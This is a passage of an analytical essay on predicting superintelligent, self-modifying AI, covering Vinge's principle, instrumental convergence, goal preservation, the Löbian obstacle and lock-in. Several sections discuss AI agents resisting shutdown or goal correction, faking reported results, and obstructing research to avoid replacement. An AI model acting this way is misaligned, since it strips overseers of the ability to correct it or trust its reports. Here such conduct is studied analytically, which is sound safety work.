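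Yampolskiy turned this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict the system's actions "precisely and consistently". His claim is compatible with a forecaster getting nine decisions out of ten right, or getting only the easy ones right. For example, a beginner can usually predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen.

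The proof also assumes that whoever can predict a decision could have made it. A reader's comment on Arbital's entry questions this by pointing out that a person could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so a person who managed one per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its thinking. But the example is a problem for the proof whether or not speed is part of intelligence. If it isn't, a patient person with enough paper is as good at chess as Deep Blue, and it is hard to say in what sense the machine is smarter. If it is, the person predicts every move without being as smart as Deep Blue, and there is no contradiction. The proof therefore works best for predictions that people make without a computer and at least as fast as the agent decides.

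A forecaster may also be able to predict an agent's decisions from information that would not help in making them. A hospital clerk who has read a surgeon's schedule can predict which operation the surgeon will perform tomorrow, but could not have chosen it. Likewise, if a superintelligence truthfully announced its plans, anyone who could read them could predict what it would do. To match an agent's ability by predicting it, a forecaster would need to know what the agent would do in any situation the forecaster might face, including ones the agent has never mentioned.

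Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent, but there are exceptions. Anyone who knows basic tic-tac-toe strategy can always draw against a perfect player, however intelligent that player is at other things. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also points out that a system less competent than people can still surprise them if it searches possibilities they find hard to think about. So strange behavior alone is poor evidence that an AI is smarter than its makers.

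For a self-modifying system, Vinge's principle matters most when someone has to approve a change. An agent that designs a more intelligent successor must accept or reject the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, compute or do. Human engineers are in the same position, and both need a basis for the decision other than a list of the successor's future actions.

### Confidence in the result

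Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's moves while being confident of the result they lead to. Chess gives an unusually exact example because players have numerical ratings. Under the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

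| Lead in rating points | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

With a lead of 800 points, 10^(−D/400) is 10⁻², or 0.01, and E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The stronger player might win 98 games out of 100 and draw the other two. The formula uses no information about moves or plans, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can apply it. But the ratings come from past games, and players so far apart seldom meet, so a forecast for an 800-point lead is partly an extrapolation from closer matches.

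A forecaster can be surer of how a game will end than of the moves that produce that ending. Arbital explains this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, the forecaster assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from those probabilities. Her expectations about the next move are then the same for both players, but she should expect Deep Blue to beat her and RandomBlue to play rather badly.

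Suppose, for example, that a game contains ten positions in which one of two moves wins and the other loses, and that the forecaster can't tell which is which, so she gives each move a probability of 50 per cent. Deep Blue will choose correctly all ten times if it can calculate far enough, while RandomBlue will do so in only one game out of 1,024.

When RandomBlue makes a move that the forecaster thought unlikely, it has probably drawn a bad one, and her prospects improve. But Deep Blue would make that move only if it rated it above every alternative, including the one she thought best. She has then probably overlooked the move's strength, and her prospects are worse than she believed.

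The forecaster knows the rules perfectly well but hasn't worked out all their consequences. With unlimited time to calculate, she could work out exactly what Deep Blue would do. RandomBlue would then make the same moves, since it draws them from her forecast, and she would expect the same result against either player. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point about Stockfish 17, a modern chess program. It then extends the point to AI systems that act in the wider world, arguing that the smarter they are, the easier it is to predict that they will achieve their goals.

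### What this kind of forecast needs

That extension is harder than chess suggests, because a chess forecaster already knows that the program is trying to win. If an equally strong program were trying to lose, she would need to forecast the opposite result. With a trained neural network, the goal is often uncertain. Arbital suggests finding a short description of what an agent's past actions have brought about and treating that as its goal. This is reasonable, but several goals can fit the same record, such as winning at chess and capturing pieces.

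The forecaster also needs evidence that the agent is competent at the task. Chess ratings summarise many games of the same kind, but nobody has a comparable record for a task that an AI will attempt for the first time. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings, which its choices encode. Where nobody can feasibly learn such a model, the agent is not guaranteed to succeed at tasks with many steps. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and this limit on competence is likely to be tighter in realistic ones.

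Finally, the outcome has to depend on competence. A superintelligence that bought one ticket in a fair lottery would be no more likely to win than anyone else. Physical law also limits what skill can achieve. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage arguing that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals, because people know the rules of chemistry very precisely.

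The domain may be larger than the forecaster thinks, though. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that switches its own transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The program's options therefore include actions outside the game. A similar problem arises when an agent uses facts that people don't know. An eleventh-century builder shown a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house.

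Even a correct forecast of the result may leave out what people most want to know, which is how the AI will achieve it. Yampolskiy argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state, and that most of them have bad side effects. An engineer might correctly predict that an AI will cut a factory's electricity bill without knowing whether it will do so by improving the machines or by switching off the fire alarms.

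### Instrumental convergence

Forecasters may be able to predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goal if many different goals require the same means. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that an intelligent agent would usually want to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its terminal goals (the things it wants for their own sake). Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He also held that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any terminal goal. If both claims are right, forecasters might be able to predict many of a superintelligence's methods but not its goals.

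In Arbital's example, engineers who found an alien machine might recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for, so they could be more certain of the builders' methods than of their purpose.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize part of this using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

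In a small example of the argument, an agent at a fork cares only about which end state it reaches, where it will stay forever. Turning left leads to one end state, and turning right leads to a junction where it can choose between two others. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, and turning left is best in only two of them. In general, whenever a reward function favours turning left, swapping the reward of the left end state with that of one on the right gives a reward function that favours turning right. So at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left, and the extra end state on the right means that more do.

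Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from that state across many possible goals. When each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of ½ and a junction with two lasting options has a power of ⅔. Turning right is therefore power-seeking in this sense, and it is optimal for most goals.

Their main theorem extends this to larger environments, for agents that care about their long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game in one permanent state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of lasting patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping the ghost, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions likewise favour avoiding being switched off,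 because shutdown closes off nearly all other futures. Keeping options open can also be benign. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, because it could never have an intact one again.

The theorem covers only perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while real AI systems are rarely optimal and rarely see everything. "Most" means most of the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards, each counted equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues, who acknowledge these limits, think designers may still find it hard to avoid rewards that favour harmful power-seeking. They also do not yet know when seeking power in their sense would take power away from anyone else.

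### Whether the methods really converge

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He concludes that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, such as acquiring resources and leaving them alone, the random desires are equally likely to favour either.

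Gallow does find three biases once he considers larger sets of options and decisions with several stages. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The bias against chance comes from averaging. If an act leads to one certain outcome, its value to the agent is the full value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low. If an act leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, its value is the average of the four, and in Gallow's model such averages are spread only half as widely. An act with a wide spread of possible values is more likely to come first among several options. (It is also more likely to come last, but that makes no difference to what the agent does.)

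None of these biases amounts to a drive for survival or resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to more later choices than the safe option, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Improving its own intelligence may also leave more to chance, since the agent can't foresee what it will want to do afterwards. When critics raised the case of power-seeking plans, Gallow replied that the bias towards later choices favours them but the bias against chance works against them, and that he did not know which would be stronger.

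Gallow and Turner et al. agree more than their titles suggest, since both find that goals chosen at random favour keeping options open. They differ over what an agent may care about. In the fork example, the agent cares only about where it ends up. Gallow lets an agent's desires cover the whole course of events, including its own acts, so it may dislike turning right. His approach is more general, but engineers mostly train AI systems to produce results, so a model in which results matter most may be closer to the systems they will build. Neither approach can settle this, because a trained system's goals are not chosen at random. Gallow calls for empirical work on what future systems will want.

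Gallow also objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with most of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first. Some people have replied that these drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can assume that the drawbacks are small without assuming something about the agent's desires.

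This answer is fair if the desires are random, but the structure of a goal can make investment worthwhile. An agent that wants to compute as many digits of π as possible over a century loses some digits while it builds more computers, but gains far more later. An agent that wants the next ten digits immediately should start calculating. So the case for instrumental convergence is stronger for large, long-lasting goals than for small, brief ones, and even knowing just the scale of an agent's goal helps a forecaster.

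Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a more basic difficulty about what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, then whether an action promotes a goal depends on which alternative it is compared with. Building a second factory makes a large output of paperclips more likely than doing nothing does, but perhaps less likely than expanding the first factory. Sharadin considers accounts of promotion based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous kind of convergence. This is a problem for the informal argument, which treats each useful thing as worth pursuing because it helps. It matters less for the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which compares the total value of each available course of action and does not need a separate notion of promotion.

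The remaining forecast is fairly weak. Many goals favour keeping options open, but fewer clearly favour accumulating resources. Even where a bias exists, it may be small. Gallow compares it to people's preference for round numbers. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to choose either.

### What past behaviour reveals

A forecaster who has watched an AI system for some time doesn't have to treat its goals as random. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much such observations can reveal about the system's behaviour in a setting where it hasn't been observed.

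They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects, and that it chooses whatever that model predicts will give the best result on average. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where people observed it. The observers can see the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the quality of the results, but not the internal model, and several models may fit everything they have seen.

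Bellot and colleagues say that an observer can rule out an action in the new setting if, in every model that fits the observations, the agent would do better by choosing something else. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to make as many patients as possible healthy. Of 100 typical patients, 40 have good blood pressure. Treatment A would make all 40 healthy, and treatment B would make 20 of them healthy. The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure, and the observer has to predict which treatment the AI will prefer for them.

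The old observations show how people with naturally good blood pressure respond, but not how the other 60 would respond once the drug has changed theirs. In the model least favourable to A, all 60 do well on B and badly on A, so A helps 40 people and B helps 80. In the model most favourable to A, the 60 do well on A and badly on B, so A helps 100 and B helps 20. The advantage of A over B, as a share of all patients, therefore lies between −0.4 and +0.8. Since it could be negative or positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though the AI was perfectly competent in the original setting.

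When the agent has no further information about each patient, the general condition for ruling out B is

P_A(z, healthy) > P_B(z, healthy) + 1 − P_B(z).

Here z is the circumstance that the new setting imposes on everyone, in this case good blood pressure. P_A(z, healthy) is the share of the original patients who would have good blood pressure naturally and become healthy on treatment A. The right-hand side is the best that B could do. Suppose 80 of the hundred original patients had good blood pressure, and A would help all 80 but B only 20 of them. In the new setting, B could help at most those 20 and the 20 patients who did not have good blood pressure naturally. That makes 40, fewer than the 80 whom A is certain to help, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose B.

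So past behaviour is informative when the new circumstances were already common in the old setting. Observing the agent in several settings narrows the range further. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any action. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range then always extends to its worst possible value, −1.

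They also relax some of the assumptions. If the AI's model is slightly inaccurate, the lower limit on A's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55 in their example. They then suppose that the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases that the doctors count as healthy. The lower limit becomes −0.64. If nobody knows how the AI's idea of health relates to the doctors', nothing about its choice can be inferred from the observations.

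People can't learn some of a system's beliefs by watching it, however long they watch. For example, they can't tell whether an AI believes a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group, because any record of its behaviour is compatible with several answers.

These limits apply to every internal model that fits the old observations, so they still hold when a system that keeps learning replaces its model with a better one, provided the new model still predicts the old setting correctly. They are not guaranteed to hold if the system changes its goal, and they don't cover actions that were unavailable when people observed the system. A self-modifying system may give itself many such actions by writing new tools.

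### When many agents adapt to one another

All of these methods predict what one agent will do in a given environment. But the environment often contains other agents, who change their behaviour in response. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this is the normal situation for a capable AI system and that most AI research ignores it. In a Markov decision process, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ is fixed. Once people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to an agent's policy π, that probability also depends on π, and records from before the agent arrived become less useful for predicting what will happen.

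Trivedi and colleagues describe an imaginary Friday evening on which three AI systems compete to book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to secure tables for its own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stand empty. Every system is competent and has a known, harmless goal, but this result is not among those goals. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as a real case, a sudden collapse and recovery of American share prices in which automated trading programs reacted to one another.

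Several outcomes may be possible even when a forecaster knows everyone's goals. If all drivers want to avoid collisions, a forecaster can predict that they will settle on one side of the road, but not which side. Trivedi and colleagues point out that small details, such as when a company releases a system and how widely, may decide which stable arrangement a society reaches. Some arrangements are much worse than others and hard to leave.

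Greater competence doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to predict from its goals. When an agent exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, it gives them a reason to change that behaviour, and the harder it exploits the pattern, the sooner they will change. For example, a trading program that profits from a predictable daily rise in a share price encourages others to buy earlier, until the rise disappears. Forecasters face a related problem, because publishing an election forecast can change who votes.

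Trivedi and colleagues describe how others adapt in such situations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". For example, an economist may be confident that firms will respond to a new pricing program but not know what they will charge. The objection is also weaker if one agent is so much more capable than all the others together that their responses hardly matter. Bostrom suspected, in his comment on Vinge, that there might be no independent competing agents. But if several self-modifying systems improve at about the same pace, none has a large lead, and Elo's formula gives each of two equally rated players an expected score of one half.

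## Whether a self-modifying agent would keep its goals

A forecast based on an agent's goals is reliable only for as long as the agent keeps those goals. Bostrom's track hypothesis, for example, predicts the far future from the values of the first superintelligence, so it assumes that the system will keep those values through every later change to itself. That assumption needs an argument, because a system that can rewrite itself may be able to rewrite its goals too.

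### Judging a change by the present goal

Omohundro expected intelligent agents to keep their goals because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still works towards it. Suppose an AI runs a small factory and wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it keeps this goal, it will make 100 paperclips. If it rewrites itself to want staples instead, it will make 100 staples and only the 5 paperclips already on the production line.

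| Choice | Paperclips | Staples | Score by its present goal | Score by the goal it would then have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch to wanting staples | 5 | 100 | 5 | 100 |

The AI has to choose while it still wants paperclips, so it compares 100 with 5 and keeps its goal. It may know that it would be perfectly satisfied after the switch, but it is trying to produce paperclips, not satisfaction. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that made them happy and indifferent to their children.

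The argument allows for exceptions. If a customer offered the factory 1,000 paperclips on condition that the AI switch to staples, its present goal would favour switching. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes a similar conclusion by Jürgen Schmidhuber about the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such a machine could change its goals only if it first proved the change useful "according to the present utility function". (A utility function represents an agent's goals by giving higher numbers to the outcomes it prefers.)

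### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out the conditions under which this argument holds. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses an action in the world, and it also chooses either the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function that it will have at the next step. It values a future as

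u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where each u is the utility of one step, between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

The formula doesn't specify whose utility function to use, or whether the agent takes into account that its modified self will choose later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that differ on these points.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Effect |
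|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy or its later one | seeks to change its goal |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent to changes |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | makes only harmless changes |

One example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent sends the command because no other option could score higher. After that, its chess moves don't affect its utility, and in the worst case it cares only about staying switched on. An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its moves however it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to sending the command and may ruin itself by accident. A realistic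 agent foresees that it would play badly after sending the command, which is a bad result by its current utility function, so it leaves that function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will score equally well on its original utility function in all the situations it reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* had proved that an agent will keep its utility function if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The newer theorem drops that requirement, so it also covers agents that choose at random between equally good options.

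Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because their definition of such an agent already includes judging everything by the present goal. The comparison with the other two agents is more informative, because all three can be extremely intelligent but only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goals. A forecaster therefore can't infer from intelligence alone that a system will keep its goals. The forecaster also needs to know how the system values its own future, which is hard to find out about a trained neural network.

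Goal preservation can also be a problem for the designers. If they specify the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. If they want the agent to learn its goal gradually from people, it has a reason to switch off the learning, because learning would change its current goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of self-deception. A realistic chess player won't rewrite its goal, but it might tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

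### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the argument at an earlier stage. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Before the factory AI abandons its goal, it is still pursuing paperclips. Afterwards it no longer wants paperclips, so it isn't neglecting any of its goals by making staples. So there seems to be no time at which it has the goal but fails to take the means.

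This is convincing when a goal disappears on its own, as when someone loses interest in collecting stamps, but less so when the change takes preparation. Suppose the factory AI schedules a training run for tonight that will make it want staples. It still wants paperclips when it schedules the run, and scheduling it means giving up 95 of them. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, choosing the next utility function is likewise an action that the agent evaluates with its present one.

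The argument for goal preservation supports a forecast that an agent's goals will survive changes it plans and understands, but it gives much less reason to expect them to survive changes the agent doesn't choose, such as the side effects of training on new data.

### How small errors can grow

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, which no real system does in a complicated world. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent only comes close. They consider an agent whose choices, taken together, are worth at most a small amount ε less than the best possible ones. If it can modify itself, the value it stands to lose from step t onwards can be as large as

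min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The second term is the most value that any agent could obtain, so it represents a complete loss.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. When γ is 0.9, a loss of one unit that begins at step 11 counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 units, when the agent plans at step 1. An agent that tolerates an error of 0.1 at step 1 may therefore accept a change that leads to a loss of about 0.29 at step 11. The possible loss grows to about 1 by step 23 and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 45, when the agent may be acting as badly as possible by its original standard. This can happen even if the first version of the agent never makes an error larger than 0.1, as measured at step 1.

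An agent that cares more about the future deteriorates more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and the initial error is still 1 per cent of the maximum value, the worst case takes 460 steps to reach a complete loss instead of 45.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth when the agent chooses perfectly but has slight errors in its utility function, its beliefs about the world or its discount rate. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), however much time has passed. Such an agent takes the best actions according to its almost correct information and never adopts a change that looks worse by that information, so modifying itself doesn't make its mistakes worse, though they can still be serious.

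This result would imply that a forecaster should worry more about an AI that modifies itself carelessly than about one whose goals were slightly wrong from the start, but it describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. They also put a fixed limit on the size of errors instead of treating large ones as rare. They stress that not every such agent would do this badly, but suspect that losses would grow similarly under more realistic models of error. The losses also come at times to which the agent gives little weight. People who cared as little about the future as the agent does would have no reason to object, but engineers often discount the future only to make the calculations manageable.

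### Approving a successor

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows how each change will affect its later behaviour. By Vinge's principle, the agent can't know this in detail if the change makes it much more intelligent. As Arbital explains, it can then reason about its successor only through general statements, such as "whatever the successor observes, it will take only actions that it has shown to be safe". This is called Vingean reflection.

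*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step, because she trusts her future self to work out the details. The driver will be about as intelligent tomorrow as she is today, whereas an agent building a far more intelligent successor has to trust something whose reasoning it may be unable to follow.

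The standard theory of rational choice doesn't help much, because it assumes that agents already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. For such an agent, knowing that its successor will choose rationally is the same as knowing what its successor will choose. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares treat an agent's ability to reason reliably about its future versions as one part of making an intelligence explosion serve human interests.

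An agent's present goals may also be too unclear to pass on. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to royal succession, in which a ruler has full power to choose an heir but no control over what the heir does later. If an agent can't write down exactly what it wants, it can't check that its successor wants the same thing. The successor would also have to decide what its predecessor would have wanted in situations the predecessor couldn't understand.

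### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that works by mathematical proof might seem to avoid these problems. Imagine an AI that takes an action only after proving it safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. It can't foresee the successor's actions, but it can reason that they will all be safe, because the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe.

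The conclusion depends on the extra assumption that whatever the system proves is true. An AI can't safely add this assumption to the system, even though it already relies on the system's proofs. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S. If the system included this assumption for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

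To see why, let S be any sentence, and let "provable" mean provable within the system. Suppose the system can prove that if S is provable, then S is true.

1. Write a sentence L that states: "If L is provable, then S is true." (Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.)
2. Suppose L were provable. The system could check the proof and so establish that L is provable. Since L states that S is true in that case, the system could go on to prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
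3. The system accepts that if S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
4. This is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. By step 2, it can therefore prove S.

These steps work for any statement S, so a system that trusted all of its own proofs could prove anything, including that 1 equals 2 or that an untested reactor is safe. An AI with a consistent system of proof therefore can't have this general trust, and without it the AI can't conclude that its successor's actions will be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

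The AI could avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker proof system, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker system. Each generation could prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

Agents that trust their future selves without justification run into what *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. On Monday it trusts that its future self will press the button, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never presses the button.

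Another approach is to study agents that reason with probabilities instead of certainties. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to these agents. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no wish to change it, so that the property repeats from one version to the next like the tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some tiling proofs for agents that reason with probabilities and follow updateless decision theory. Such agents do whatever they would have wanted to commit themselves to before they learned which situation they were in. They have little need to rewrite their code to bind their future selves, because they already act as if they had made the useful commitments.

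In the most realistic of these proofs, the agent knows that its later decisions will follow the same rule but doesn't know what the rule will select. Demski and colleagues show that this agent will never strictly prefer to modify itself. They assume that rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks, and that each modification changes just one later decision. They also assume that the agent doesn't underestimate how good its later choice will be. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and acknowledge that it comes close to violating Vinge's principle. The proofs concern an agent that keeps using the same decision rule, so they provide little evidence about a successor that thinks very differently.

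The Löbian obstacle is thus a serious problem for an agent that insists on proof, but engineers don't work that way. They test a program, find that it works and accept some risk. An AI could do the same with its successors, but the risk accumulates over a long series of changes. If each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of altering the goal, independently of the others, the goal has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand changes. If the risk is one in a million, the chance of survival is 99.9 per cent. Forecasting goals over many generations would therefore require a very accurate estimate of the failure rate for a single change, and a few dozen successful changes wouldn't be enough to distinguish between these two rates.

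### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

An agent that cares about its goals and can't be sure of passing them on might decide not to build a successor. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. It might have different goals, and it would be better at achieving them.

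An AI seems to have an advantage over people in preserving its goal, because it can copy the instructions that define it. Salib doubts that copying would be enough. Suppose a paperclip AI was trained with a reward only for the clips it made itself. If it gives its successor the same reward, the successor will want to make clips itself and will compete with its creator for metal.

The two systems might learn different goals from the same reward. The original AI may have learned to value bending metal because doing so earned rewards during its training. The successor might find that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and come to value casting. From the original's point of view, the successor would be wasting metal, however many clips it produced. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved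 it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. An AI that wanted to pass on such a goal would first have to find it among billions of parameters, which people can't yet do reliably.

Whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and giving a successor its own goals. Salib expects recognition to come first, because ordinary people can follow the argument for AI risk but few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody knows how to align a much more capable one. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If giving a successor the right goals were easy, AIs could improve themselves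 without hesitation, but people would probably have solved that problem already. He also thinks AIs could agree to hold back more easily than companies or countries can, for instance by showing one another their code.

Critics have replied that an AI could improve in many ways without changing its goals, such as by running on faster chips, gathering more knowledge, or building specialised tools that have no goals of their own. Salib accepts that the risk would be lower with faster hardware, but argues that building chips would take a long series of actions that people might notice. He adds that a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities. His argument works better for hardware than for the other examples, because an AI that learns more chemistry can become far more capable without anyone retraining it.

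Another objection is that caution would restrain the wrong systems. An AI with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might find it easier to check that its successor shares that goal than an AI with goals as complicated as ours. If so, the AIs that waited longest to modify themselves would be those with the most human-like values. This isn't certain, because even a simple goal may be hard to find in a trained network.

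An AI may also be in danger if it does nothing. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to make 100 clips if it stays in use, but thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its owners will replace it before it makes any. If it does not modify itself, it can expect to make only 10 clips. If an improved version would be certain to avoid replacement and could make 100 clips, then even a 30 per cent chance that it still wanted clips would raise the expected number to 30. The AI would modify itself because it cares about its goal. Salib recognises that people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones, but he treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research.

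Salib's prediction also applies only to AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve. AI agents already write code and run experiments for AI research because people ask them to, and Salib sets aside the possibility that people will use systems with no awareness of their own goals for this work. Progress could therefore continue even if he is right about what a goal-directed AI would prefer. His argument still supports a narrower forecast, that an AI will be more cautious about changes that might alter its goals the more it cares about preserving them and the less able it is to check its successors. So a forecaster who expects an AI's goals to last has some reason to be less confident that its abilities will keep rising at the same rate.

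### How long goals could last

If AI developers or AIs themselves learn to pass on goals reliably, the result might be lock-in, a state in which some goals or institutions stay in force for a very long time. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

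Human institutions change partly because their members die. A dictator's successors have their own ambitions, and later judges read a constitution differently from the people who wrote it. Digital minds needn't age, and engineers can copy them exactly. An institution could store a complete copy of the AI it first put in charge, or of a human mind if people learn to emulate one on a computer. When a new question arose, the institution could run the stored copy and ask it what the original rules meant.

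Stored data can decay, but error correction makes losing information extremely unlikely. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals in different places. Each year it compares them and, wherever they differ, restores the majority version. If an item has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong in each copy, the chance that it is wrong in at least two of the three is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in a hundred million, and with 21 it is less than one in 10²⁷. These figures assume that the copies fail independently.

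Even if the goals are stored perfectly, the AIs that carry them out may drift away from them if they keep learning. The institution could limit this drift by regularly restarting the AIs from saved versions and having them check one another. But these measures would restrict self-modification, so the institution's future would be easier to predict partly because its AIs couldn't change very much.

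The institution would also need enough economic and military power to defeat any rival, which in practice means support from most of the world's major powers or victory over them. Its founders would need to know how to give an AI the goals they intended. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such an arrangement would be feasible, not that it will happen. Even someone sure that lock-in was coming might not know whose values would prevail.

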